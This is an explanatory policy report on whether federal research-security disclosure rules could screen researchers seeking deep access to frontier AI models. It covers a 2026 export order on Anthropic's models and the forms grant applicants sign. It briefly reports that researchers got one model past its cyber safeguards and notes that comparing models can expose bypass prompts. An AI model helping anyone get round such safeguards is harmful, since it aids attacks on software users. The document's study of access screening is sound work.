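# Foreign-Influence and Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure Rules as a Screen for Researchers Seeking Deep AI Model Access

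## Insider risk, deep model access and foreign ties: the background

Research security is the part of US policy that protects openly conducted, publicly funded research from misappropriation and foreign interference. Its central tool is the disclosure rule, which requires researchers who want federal money to report outside funding, posts, affiliations and interests, including foreign ones. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, face a related problem. Suppose a university researcher asks one of them for a model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. She also asks for a version of the model without safeguards, which would answer dangerous questions instead of refusing them. The company has to decide whether to trust her, and it could borrow the government's disclosure rules to do so.

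Her request is reasonable. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers who can only prompt a model will miss dangerous capabilities that examining its internals would reveal. They are writing about evaluators whom a developer invites in before a release, but the argument also applies to a university lab. Refusing her request could therefore leave dangerous capabilities undetected.

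### What she would see that a customer does not

An ordinary user types a prompt into the public product and reads the answer, without seeing the safeguards behind it. The developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests and has usually added filters, called classifiers, that screen prompts and answers. Deep model access means access to anything beyond this public product: the weights, internal activations, fine-tuning (further training on the researcher's own data), unreleased models, or versions with safeguards removed.

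Charnock and colleagues classify access by how much of a model's internals a tester can see. Black-box access lets her send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. White-box access adds full activations, the ability to change them, and gradients, the signals that developers use to adjust a model in training. The model without safeguards counts as black-box access because the tester sees only prompts and answers. Activations count as grey-box if she may only observe them and white-box if she may also alter them. Depth of access is not a very good guide to danger. Of the two things she requested, the model without safeguards is the one a malicious person could use the same afternoon, for instance by asking it for help with a cyberattack, an example the paper gives.

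The worst thing a researcher with deep access could leak is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a thief would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that pushes a developer toward caution, and might run the model without its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly warns that a company can protect its public product well but its internal systems badly, and that the product's safeguards may no longer matter once the weights are leaked.

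But the researcher in the example did not ask for the weights, and access to activations does not give her the weight file. Charnock and colleagues say that white-box access could let a tester reverse-engineer internal parameters and perhaps even weights, but that the risk is lower if the tester works through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. In her case, the risk of weight theft is small and depends more on how the company sets up the access than on who she is.

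Two other kinds of secret are much more closely tied to the access she requested. Using a model stripped of its refusals, she would see what it can really do, including capabilities the developer has not announced and may never release. If she compares that model with the public one, or studies how the classifiers respond, she may also learn which prompts get past the safeguards. A list of those prompts is short, portable and useful to someone with only an ordinary account.

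*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organization RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how, including training methods, that make AI systems better or cheaper. Unlike model weights, which sit in a file that a company can lock up, these insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are small enough to leak through a casual conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it or knows a buyer who does.

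Activations and model outputs reveal some things about a model's design, though probably not how it was trained. A university researcher is more likely to come across such methods through contact that surrounds the access, such as calls with the company's engineers, documents about training data, or a visit to the office. Charnock and colleagues also raise a case that involves no foreign ties, in which an evaluator who works for several AI companies unintentionally carries know-how from one to the next.

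They consider leaks by outside testers unlikely and think companies can manage the risk with technical limits, nondisclosure agreements, accounts that expire and, where someone needs to come on site, personnel screening. This is a judgment rather than a measured rate, and reasonable people could put the risk higher for some projects than for others. Apart from screening, most of these measures work the same way whoever the researcher is.

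### Insider risk and the two kinds of conflict

Security agencies can count someone as an insider even if she has no badge or salary from the company. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include people to whom an organization has given sensitive information.

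Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorized access will, knowingly or not, use it to cause harm, for example by leaking secrets. The harm can be accidental, as when a researcher leaves a laptop full of activation data on a train. Until 2023 the British security agency NPSA defined an insider as a person who exploits legitimate access or intends to. It then dropped intent from the definition, reasoning that "if you have people, you have risk", and kept the separate term "insider threat" for people who intend harm or are likely to cause it. A check on foreign ties helps mostly against deliberate harm and does little to prevent accidents.

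Agencies also differ over whose harm counts. CISA refers to harm to the organization, while the US Department of Commerce defines insider risk as harm to the security of the United States. If the researcher passes a training trick to a rival company in California, she has hurt the developer but not clearly the country. A developer that adopts government rules also adopts the government's idea of harm, which is narrower than its own in some ways and wider in others.

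A conflict of interest is a financial or personal interest that could bias a researcher's work or decisions. For example, a researcher has a conflict if they own shares in one AI company and test the safety of a competitor's model. The federal definition in the National Science Foundation's *National Security Presidential Memorandum-33 Implementation Guidance Appendix* (2023) is narrower. It covers only significant financial interests that belong to the researcher, a spouse or dependent children and could directly and significantly affect the research.

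AI security has real examples of its own. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend more security testing and auditing of AI companies, and three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells those services. They state this at the front of the paper, and RAND showed the statement to the peer reviewers and asked them to look for signs of bias. That is disclosure working as people usually intend it: the interest stays, and readers can allow for it. (The paper's list of priorities also includes vetting people for access to sensitive AI capabilities, although that item is not among the ten that the experts it consulted ranked as most important.)

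A conflict of commitment arises when a person's obligations to two employers or funders compete for the same time or loyalty. A professor who has promised most of her working week to each of two universities has one. NSF's definition also covers obligations to share information improperly with others or to withhold it from an employer or funder. These information obligations are the most relevant part for an AI developer, because a researcher whose contract with a second laboratory requires her to report everything she learns has agreed to disclose the developer's secrets before she gets access to them.

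A conflict of interest or commitment is not in itself misconduct, and it can arise without any foreign tie. A consulting job across town can create a conflict of commitment, just as a foreign post can. US policy gives foreign ties special attention because officials worry about governments that use them to acquire technology. That concern is about who is behind the tie, which is separate from whether the tie gives the researcher competing interests or obligations.

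### Controlling information and examining ties

The United States has two older ways to keep technical knowledge from its adversaries, classification and export control. Under classification, the government marks information as secret and restricts it to people with a clearance and a reason to see it. Under export control, the holder of certain technology may need a license before sharing it, even with a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Both restrict information based on what it is and how dangerous it would be in the wrong hands.

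The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the federal research security framework as largely an effort to find and reduce risks in researchers' relationships and behavior. Officials ask who pays researchers, where else they work and what commitments they have made. Officials generally leave the content of the research alone, and any reduction in a foreign government's access to the results is a side effect.

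The contrast is not absolute, because export licensing officers also consider the recipient's nationality and institution, as a law-firm article on the legal news site Mondaq explains. Still, export control mainly concerns the transfer of goods and technology, whereas research-security disclosure covers a researcher's ties even if she passes nothing on. The disclosure form is much the same for a harmless project as for a sensitive one.

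### The 1985 principle, and why it came under pressure

Officials began scrutinizing researchers partly because an earlier administration had largely ruled out restricting what scientists could share. In the early 1980s, US officials feared that Soviet engineers were building weapons with American science, and some wanted tighter control over papers and even conversations between scientists. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little of it.

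In September 1985 Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It contains the rule that American universities still cite: "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the agency must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides otherwise. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1985), the policy responded to many people's fear that efforts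 to stop the transfer of sensitive technology would also restrict the free exchange of basic science.

Export controls on dual-use technology (technology with both civil and military uses) also generally exclude technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. According to Mondaq, this holds even when a collaborator comes from a country of concern. The exclusion applies only if the researchers accept no limits on the work for proprietary or national security reasons.

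The 1985 directive is still in force, but a 2024 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, lists several changes since it was issued. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the report, commercial innovation now matters more to military strength, academic research is closer to products, the internet has spread research across the globe, and China has become a competitor whose government deliberately joins civilian and military technology. The directive anticipated a little of this when it warned that closer ties between government, universities and industry might create a bigger problem later. Despite the changes, JASON concluded that the directive's principles remain valid.

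Politicians have been less sure about open research. NSPM-33, the *National Security Presidential Memorandum* of January 2021, affirms it but states that some governments, including China's, exploit it without offering the same openness in return. Some in Congress want to go further. Mondaq describes a September 2025 bill, still a draft in early 2026, that would deny federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with a range of Chinese institutions. The bill would restrict the choice of partner but leave the results free for anyone to read, tightening security without changing the 1985 wording.

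People who defend the principle also argue from security. They say that controls weaken the country they are meant to protect if they slow American science or drive talented people away from it. This argument deserves as much weight as the worry about theft, and the Congressional Research Service treats the tension between the two as central to the debate. Both sides accept that theft and controls can each do harm, but they disagree about how much.

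### Five steps

The regime that grew up after 2021 has a simple skeleton.

1. Disclose. A researcher who applies for federal money lists her outside support, paid or in kind, along with her posts, affiliations and any part in a foreign government's programs.
2. Prohibit. Some ties are off limits even if she reports them, above all membership in what the law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment program.
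3. Check. Agencies and universities look for ties that she left out or described wrongly.
4. Decide. The agency judges the ties that it knows about, sometimes with a risk matrix (a table that turns ties into decisions), and accepts them, asks for changes or refuses the money.
5. Sanction. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose the grant or her eligibility for future ones, and in some cases faces prosecution, as happened under the Justice Department's China Initiative.

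If a researcher has a tie that raises concerns, the agency considers it when making its decision if she discloses it, and sanctions her if she conceals it and the check catches her. None of these steps detects leaks. They assess researchers' ties and their honesty about those ties, so they prevent leaks only to the extent that these two things predict who will leak.

Congress and the White House designed these rules for grants and open science, not for company secrets. The 2021 memorandum covers research that the government funds, houses or staffs, so it doesn't cover work an AI developer does itself with its own money. Reagan's definition of fundamental research expressly excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Grant-funded scientists usually publish their results eventually, so officials mostly protect unpublished data, public money and the honesty of the funding process,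 but an AI developer wants to keep some of its secrets permanently.

A university researcher who signs a nondisclosure agreement to get a model's activations has accepted a proprietary restriction, so that part of her work may no longer count as fundamental research. Export rules might then apply to what she shares with a foreign student in her own lab. Her federal disclosure form goes to her university or funding agency, not to the AI company. The access provision in the White House memorandum directs agency heads to track who uses federal research facilities and to vet foreign visitors, but it covers government laboratories, not a private company's model.

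## How AI developers and the US government now screen people for model access

No federal disclosure rule covers access to a private company's model, so AI developers mostly decide for themselves who gets it. But in June 2026 the US government restricted access to one company's models by nationality for eighteen days.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of the researchers' report.

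On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter's text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. The order therefore applied to a customer in Paris, an Indian graduate student in California on a student visa, and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas.

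The US government's order to suspend foreigners' access arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all users, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained.

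Two weeks later Lutnick loosened the order for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a June 26 letter that removed the license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. A foreign engineer's access to Mythos 5 now depended on whether their employer was approved, not on their nationality or individual trustworthiness. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

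On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The withdrawal expressly covered foreign persons inside the United States, as his announcement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* shows. The German broadcaster DW reported that he acted after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactive work on security.

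Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards between June 12 and June 30, and neither of its two accounts of that period suggests it learned anything new about its users. It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also tested older and weaker models and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the government used a nationality rule to deal with a flaw that an American could have exploited just as easily.

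Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the department's action had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### How showing someone a technology can count as exporting it

The order could apply to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) explain the ordinary procedure, which is much narrower than the June order. Under that procedure, a company needs a license only if it would need one to ship the same technology to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

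If an engineer from Iran works on controlled chip designs in Texas, showing her the designs counts as an export to Iran. If she becomes a Canadian citizen, it counts as an export to Canada, which may need no license. If she gets a green card, the rule no longer applies to her. Her knowledge, friends and family may be the same at each stage.

A license application covers one person, and at that stage the government considers more than her citizenship. The company applying sends her résumé, with all her citizenships, education, jobs, research, publications and military service, and explains any gaps. The Bureau uses this to judge whether she might pass the technology to someone who should not have it. Its stated policy is to approve the application if that risk is acceptable and the company agrees to conditions. The guidelines list her employment history but not her research funding or her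 commitments to other sponsors, which a federal grant officer would want to know first.

The June order also depended on a new reading of the word "export". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks it now.

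Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly considers it a stretch to say that Anthropic has released its technology to a person who prompts Fable 5, because she gets an answer and never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The government's best reply is probably that enough access could amount to a transfer through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to source code.

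An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. Lifting the controls did not remove the risk for later models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the resolution applied only to these two models and that the government could take similar action against any developer.

These objections are stronger for ordinary customers than for people with deep access. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving a person the weights probably is a release of technology. Access to activations falls between ordinary cloud use and having the weights. A foreign researcher who studies activations learns something about how the model works inside that a cloud customer does not, and neither legal analysis covers this situation.

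Even without the June order, a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology in some cases, according to Just Security. A tester who checks before release whether a model can help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks may therefore receive controlled information by running the test. Chinese nationals face a greater difficulty because the government's policy under the arms-export rules is to deny licenses for them. Just Security expects that companies would have to keep some employees away from weapons-related tests, though not from the models in general. So some nationality screening may apply to safety testing however the courts interpret "export".

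### NSPM-11 and the offer of help with vetting

A week before the letter, President Trump signed a memorandum that takes a softer approach, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It has little in common with the similarly named NSPM-33, the 2021 memorandum behind the disclosure rules for federally funded research. NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, and it does not require researchers to disclose anything.

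Only one paragraph bears on access. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence on threats, joint attempts to break into systems, better security for data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting".

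The memorandum contains only those four words on the subject. It does not specify which people the government would vet, what it would look for, or whether a person could challenge the result. "Personnel" most naturally means employees, so the offer may not cover outside researchers, although nothing in the text excludes them.

Companies might well want the help, because they cannot see intelligence files and state law limits how they can investigate people. In California, where most leading developers have their headquarters, an employer that orders an outside firm's investigative report on someone must disclose the inquiry to that person, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should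 not hand a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation.

That would get around the problem, but the person under review might lose a job or a project without learning why, and mistakes in the file would be hard to correct. The California law protects people in employment checks, so it may not cover an outside researcher who is not applying for a job.

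Officials had also considered a stricter measure than the memorandum. According to Just Security, which cites reporting by The Information, they had floated barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models altogether, but industry opposition kept the ban out of an executive order on AI in early June.

### What developers ask of people who want fewer safeguards

In their own programs, developers instead start by asking who an applicant is, where she works and what she plans to do.

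Anthropic publishes its terms in most detail for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in the version of October 6, 2026, loosens the cyber safeguards for approved users at three levels:

- Defense Access is for work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers. They show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
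- Red Team Access is for authorized attacks on an organization's systems to find weaknesses. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users. They have to provide evidence of skill and a track record, such as professional certifications, credit for finding a known vulnerability or a redacted test report.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each organization together with the US government.

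A university can apply as an organization. For the upper two levels, it would have to attest that it has certain security controls, including background checks. Anthropic's page does not specify what those checks must cover, so in practice the company relies on the university to have vetted its own people.

The page has no question about nationality, foreign funding, second jobs or conflicts of interest. Anthropic may still consider them, since the application form may contain more questions or reviewers may ask them. The joint review with the government is the most likely place for a check on foreign ties, and applicants might not know if one took place.

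OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, whose application form is now titled *Request Daybreak Access*. According to OpenAI's help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considers identity and trust checks, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Individuals go through a government ID check, and OpenAI also looks at signals such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 1, 2026, they have also needed a physical security key to log in. The key makes it harder for someone else to take over an approved account, but it doesn't prevent approved users from misusing their access.

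OpenAI's terms partly resemble a disclosure rule, because an organization that applies must answer truthfully and tell OpenAI in writing if an answer stops being true. A false answer, or a failure to update one, is a material breach of contract. The terms also forbid using the service to help sanctioned entities. They contain no clause on foreign funding, outside posts or conflicts of interest, so applicants have to report these only if the application form asks about them. The closest thing to a rule on foreign ties appears in IT Brief New Zealand, which reports that OpenAI is tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". That sounds more like a rule about places and institutions than about an individual's commitments to others.

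Biology has separate programs. Anthropic's cyber program leaves the company's biology safeguards in place at every level. The blogger George Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the company has announced a Life Sciences Verification Program for people whose work those safeguards block.

Identity checks also exist outside these programs, but they are patchy. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked organizations that want certain new models through its API to have a representative show official ID, according to heise online's *AI access only with verification*. Anthropic introduced a policy in June 2026 that lets it ask consumers, but not business customers, for ID, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. An ID check does not necessarily establish nationality. Anthropic's cyber program accepts a driver's license,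 which usually shows identity but not citizenship, so its check would not have been enough to comply with the June order.

The researcher from the previous section wants activations and a model without safeguards, and these programs offer only part of that. Even the highest level of Anthropic's cyber program loosens just one set of safeguards on a model she still reaches through the normal product, and it doesn't let her see the model's internals. Developers usually grant that kind of access through private arrangements, and the rules for it are much harder to find.

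### Choosing testers before a release

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and its own staff spend thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic's June 12 statement names the two government testers but not the private ones, and it does not say how the company chose them or whether it asked about their other clients.

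That last question matters because Charnock and colleagues worry that know-how could pass between an evaluator's clients. A testing firm could also have a financial reason to please the company that chose it. A conflict-of-interest question would address both concerns, which have little to do with foreign governments.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defense think tank, describes the rules for access as fragmented and improvised by each company. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if a company turns them down. Independent evaluators do not yet have an agreed standard for how much access their work requires. Under the European Union's code of practice, AI developers should provide "appropriate access," but the code does not define the term. RUSI sees good reasons to give vetted experts more access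 than the public, including to versions of models without guardrails, but objects that nobody outside the companies can check how the vetting works.

The government is becoming more involved in this choice. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promises designated government partners earlier access to models that matter for national security, with its technical staff working alongside the government's evaluators. According to Mayer Brown, on the day Lutnick approved his list for Mythos 5, another developer released new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and told the government who was taking part. An independent researcher could need approval from both officials and the company, with no published standard from either.

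Developers publish less about how they screen their own employees. In other industries, firms with controlled technology use a technology control plan, a set of written procedures for who may see what, which covers physical and computer security, training and staff screening. Just Security argues that AI companies should adopt such plans and record employees' questions to internal models and the answers, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Anthropic's statement of June 12 mentions its foreign employees but does not describe how the company vets them.

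### Passports and obligations

The June order would have kept a Canadian researcher working at an American university on a visa from using Fable 5, even if she had no outside income. It was not aimed at an American colleague whose consulting contract with a foreign laboratory requires him to report whatever he learns about new AI models. He would have lost access only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

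A disclosure rule would probably reverse this, because it screens people by their obligations rather than their nationality. She would have little to report beyond her university post. He would have to list the contract, and the company could refuse him access or ask him to end the contract first.

A passport is easier to verify than a foreign contract. A company that sets up the check in advance can get a definite answer from a passport, whereas a contract may be known only to the people who signed it. A disclosure rule therefore depends on applicants telling the truth, or on someone being able to find out when they don't. People who favor nationality rules can also argue that a government may pressure its citizens, or their relatives at home, even when they have signed nothing, so an applicant could fill in a disclosure form honestly and still be at risk. But a rule that excludes every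 foreign person also excludes a Canadian who is under no such pressure, and prevents her from contributing.

Under one provision of American arms-export rules, nationality alone does not bar an employee from military technical data, according to Just Security. The employer can instead screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business ties. The screening questions are similar to those on a disclosure form. But companies use this screening for foreign employees, so an American with a foreign consulting contract could still go unquestioned.

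## What a funded researcher must disclose

An American who applies for a federal research grant usually has to report any foreign consulting contract. The federal disclosure rules apply to senior researchers of every nationality and cover American money as well as foreign. To comply, researchers fill in and sign two forms, a biographical sketch and a list of their current and pending support.

### From the statute to the form

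The duty to disclose comes from section 223 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law in January 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* (2026), Congress directed federal agencies to require applicants for research funding to disclose all current and pending research support. Most agencies already collected lists of grants, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that as of fiscal 2018 most did not ask applicants about nonfinancial conflicts of interest.

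Later that month President Trump signed NSPM-33, which went further. *US Expanding Disclosure Requirements for Scientists* (Ambrose, 2021) reports that the memorandum required disclosure of jobs and appointments, including honorary and unpaid ones, and of any participation in a foreign government's talent program or application to join one. It also extended some of these duties to people who review grant proposals or sit on agencies' advisory committees.

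The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research universities, complained that the memorandum and its accompanying report went "well beyond" the statute. COGR asked the White House to exempt in-kind help in collaborations that exist only to co-author openly published research. Maria Zuber, then MIT's vice president for research, said that some of the recommendations were so ambiguous that universities would struggle to know whether they were complying.

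The Biden administration kept the memorandum and explained how to apply it in *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2022). Officials promised model forms within 120 days, according to the University of South Alabama's *Summary of NSTC Guidance for Implementing NSPM-33 Disclosure Requirements* (2022). NSF released the final forms in November 2023, nearly two years later. In February 2024 the White House science office told all agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research to require these forms.

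NSF has required the Common Forms since May 20, 2024. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, planned to follow in May 2025 but postponed the change. NIH (2025) then announced a start date of January 25, 2026. After that date, it at first only warned people who submitted the old forms. NIH's *Announcement of Upcoming System Enforcement of Common Forms* (2026) set May 8, 2026, as the day its system would begin rejecting them.

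Other agencies have followed different timelines. COGR's *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025) shows that by September 2025 the Department of Energy's funding notices specified the common format. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used NSF's version, while practice varied among other Pentagon units. NASA had announced that it would adopt the forms with a few changes, and its current support form appears to date from August 2026.

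### Who signs, and when

The duty to disclose falls on each "covered individual", also called a senior or key person, meaning someone who contributes substantively to the project's scientific work and whom the agency designates as covered. In practice, this includes the principal investigator, who leads the project, and other senior researchers, but usually not graduate students. The report that accompanied NSPM-33 recommended that universities also collect disclosures from postdocs, student researchers and long-term visitors, but the federal forms do not require this.

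As a result, the people who run the experiments day to day may never sign anything. In a university lab that studies an AI model's activations, the person who handles the data could easily be a graduate student.

Researchers submit the forms when they apply, although some agencies collect the support form later, shortly before making an award. NSPM-33 called for updates at least once a year, but under the final support form each agency sets the timing and can ask for an update before the award or at any point during it. The signature must be less than a year old when the researcher submits the form. If she accepts a foreign post a month after signing, the agency may not learn of it until the next update. The Congressional Research Service notes that more frequent updates could reveal new ties but would create more paperwork for agencies, universities and researchers.

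### The biographical sketch

The biographical sketch is a standardized résumé that agencies use to judge whether a person is qualified for the project. It lists the person's education, appointments and positions, and up to ten publications or other products.

The list of positions matters most for research security. The *Common Biographical Sketch* covers any titled academic, professional or institutional position, paid or unpaid, whether full-time, part-time or voluntary, including adjunct, visiting and honorary posts. Each entry gives the organization and its location, so an official can see that a professor holds a visiting chair in Singapore, but not what she has promised in return for it.

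The rules are less clear about older posts. NIH's instructions, as the University of Hawaii (2026) reproduces them, cover professional appointments only if they were active in the last three years, but cover academic and institutional appointments from the whole career. They describe academic and institutional appointments as typically being with a person's main employer. An honorary professorship abroad that ended four years ago is academic but was not with the researcher's main employer. A careful researcher could read the rule either way, and can avoid the problem by listing the post.

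### Current and pending support

The second form covers the research resources that a researcher has or expects to get, whoever provides them. NSF's *Common Form for Current and Pending (Other) Support* (2023) has an entry for each active project and each pending proposal, including the one she is submitting. For each, she lists the funder, where the work happens, the dates, the total amount, the aims and any overlap with the new proposal. NSF estimates that the form takes two hours on average.

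The researcher also reports how many months a year she will work on each project, paid or unpaid. An official can add these up. If a professor has promised five months to one US grant, four to another and five to a laboratory abroad, her commitments total fourteen months a year, and at least one funder will get less work than she agreed to.

A separate part of the form covers in-kind contributions, which are resources other than cash, such as laboratory space, equipment, data or a student's help. The researcher must report a contribution only if it is worth at least $5,000 and requires some of her time. She could therefore borrow a $100,000 instrument from a foreign institute without reporting it in this part, as long as the loan took none of her time. The common form narrowed the requirement for NIH, which used to ask for an estimate for every in-kind contribution, whatever its value.

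If the researcher will use the contribution on the project she is proposing, she describes it in the proposal's section on facilities and other resources instead of on the support form. She does not list gifts on the form either, but the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Current and Pending / Other Support for Proposals and Awards* counts something as a gift only if it is given without expectation of anything in return.

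Deep access to an AI model might count as an in-kind contribution. NSF's examples include data, goods and services, and access to an unreleased model could well be worth more than $5,000 and take up a researcher's time. But the form does not mention model access, and the researcher would have to estimate the value of something with no market price.

In 2021, NSF did not require researchers to disclose consulting that their appointment permitted and that complied with their university's policies on outside work, according to the trade newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2021). Under the common form, a researcher must report a consulting job if she will do research as part of it, or if it relates to her research and could affect her funding, her time commitments or scientific integrity. She must also report any consulting job, however short, whose contract requires her to conceal her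 ties to the client.

Researchers must also disclose contracts to take part in programs sponsored by foreign governments or other foreign entities. They must report any research funding from a foreign government's talent program, even if it reaches them through an intermediary and they never joined the program.

NIH also requires universities to submit copies of researchers' contracts for foreign posts, with English translations, under its *Current and Pending (Other) Support Common Form*. It collects them after the initial application, for instance when it is considering an award. These contracts are probably the most informative documents in the process. An entry on the form shows that a post exists, but the contract may show that the researcher has agreed to share her results with a foreign employer or give it rights to her inventions. A contract may also forbid her to show it to anyone.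 Ambrose reports that COGR's members raised this problem in 2021.

Many ties do not belong on the support form. The Congressional Research Service notes that foreign money may not need reporting if it does not support a person's research, and that a broader reporting requirement might reveal more risks but intrude on privacy. NSF tells researchers to leave out personal details such as marital status and home address. The form has no field for citizenship, relatives abroad or shareholdings.

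### Financial interests and the university

Shareholdings fall under older rules on financial conflicts of interest. For NIH grants, a federal regulation (42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F) requires a researcher to report her financial interests, and those of her spouse and dependent children, to her university rather than to NIH.

The thresholds depend on whether the company is publicly traded. If it is, the researcher adds the payments she received over the past twelve months to the value of her shares, and reports the interest if the total exceeds $5,000. If the company is private, she reports payments above $5,000 and any shares, whatever their value. In both cases, she reports the interest only if it relates to her work for the university.

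University officials then decide whether the interest could bias the NIH-funded research. If they think it could, they draw up a plan to manage the conflict and report it to NIH. Otherwise, they usually don't tell NIH about the interest. According to Report on Research Compliance, NSF also relies on universities, and requires organizations with 50 or more employees to keep a conflict-of-interest policy with annual reporting.

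This arrangement suits its original purpose of stopping money from biasing results. A university knows more than an agency about what its professors work on, and it can ask a colleague to check the data. But the university also gains from the grant, so it has a reason to judge a conflict manageable.

The rules also miss unpaid posts because they cover only financial conflicts. A professor with an unpaid title at a foreign university has no financial interest to report, even if she has promised that university the first look at her results. Most agencies can find such conflicts of commitment only through the two disclosure forms. COGR notes that the Department of Energy proposed in June 2024 to make universities adopt a separate policy on conflicts of commitment, but had not issued a final rule by September 2025.

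### One professor's answers

Suppose a biology professor at an American university applies to NIH for a grant. She already has an NSF grant. She spends two months each summer in a paid research post at a German university and holds an unpaid honorary title at a Japanese university. A visiting doctoral student, whose own government pays his stipend, works in her lab. She also owns shares in a private biotech start-up.

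| Tie | Biographical sketch | Support form | Report to her university |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF grant | No | Yes | No |
| Paid summer research post | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it paid more than $5,000 in the past year |
| Unpaid honorary title | Yes | Only if it brings research support | No |
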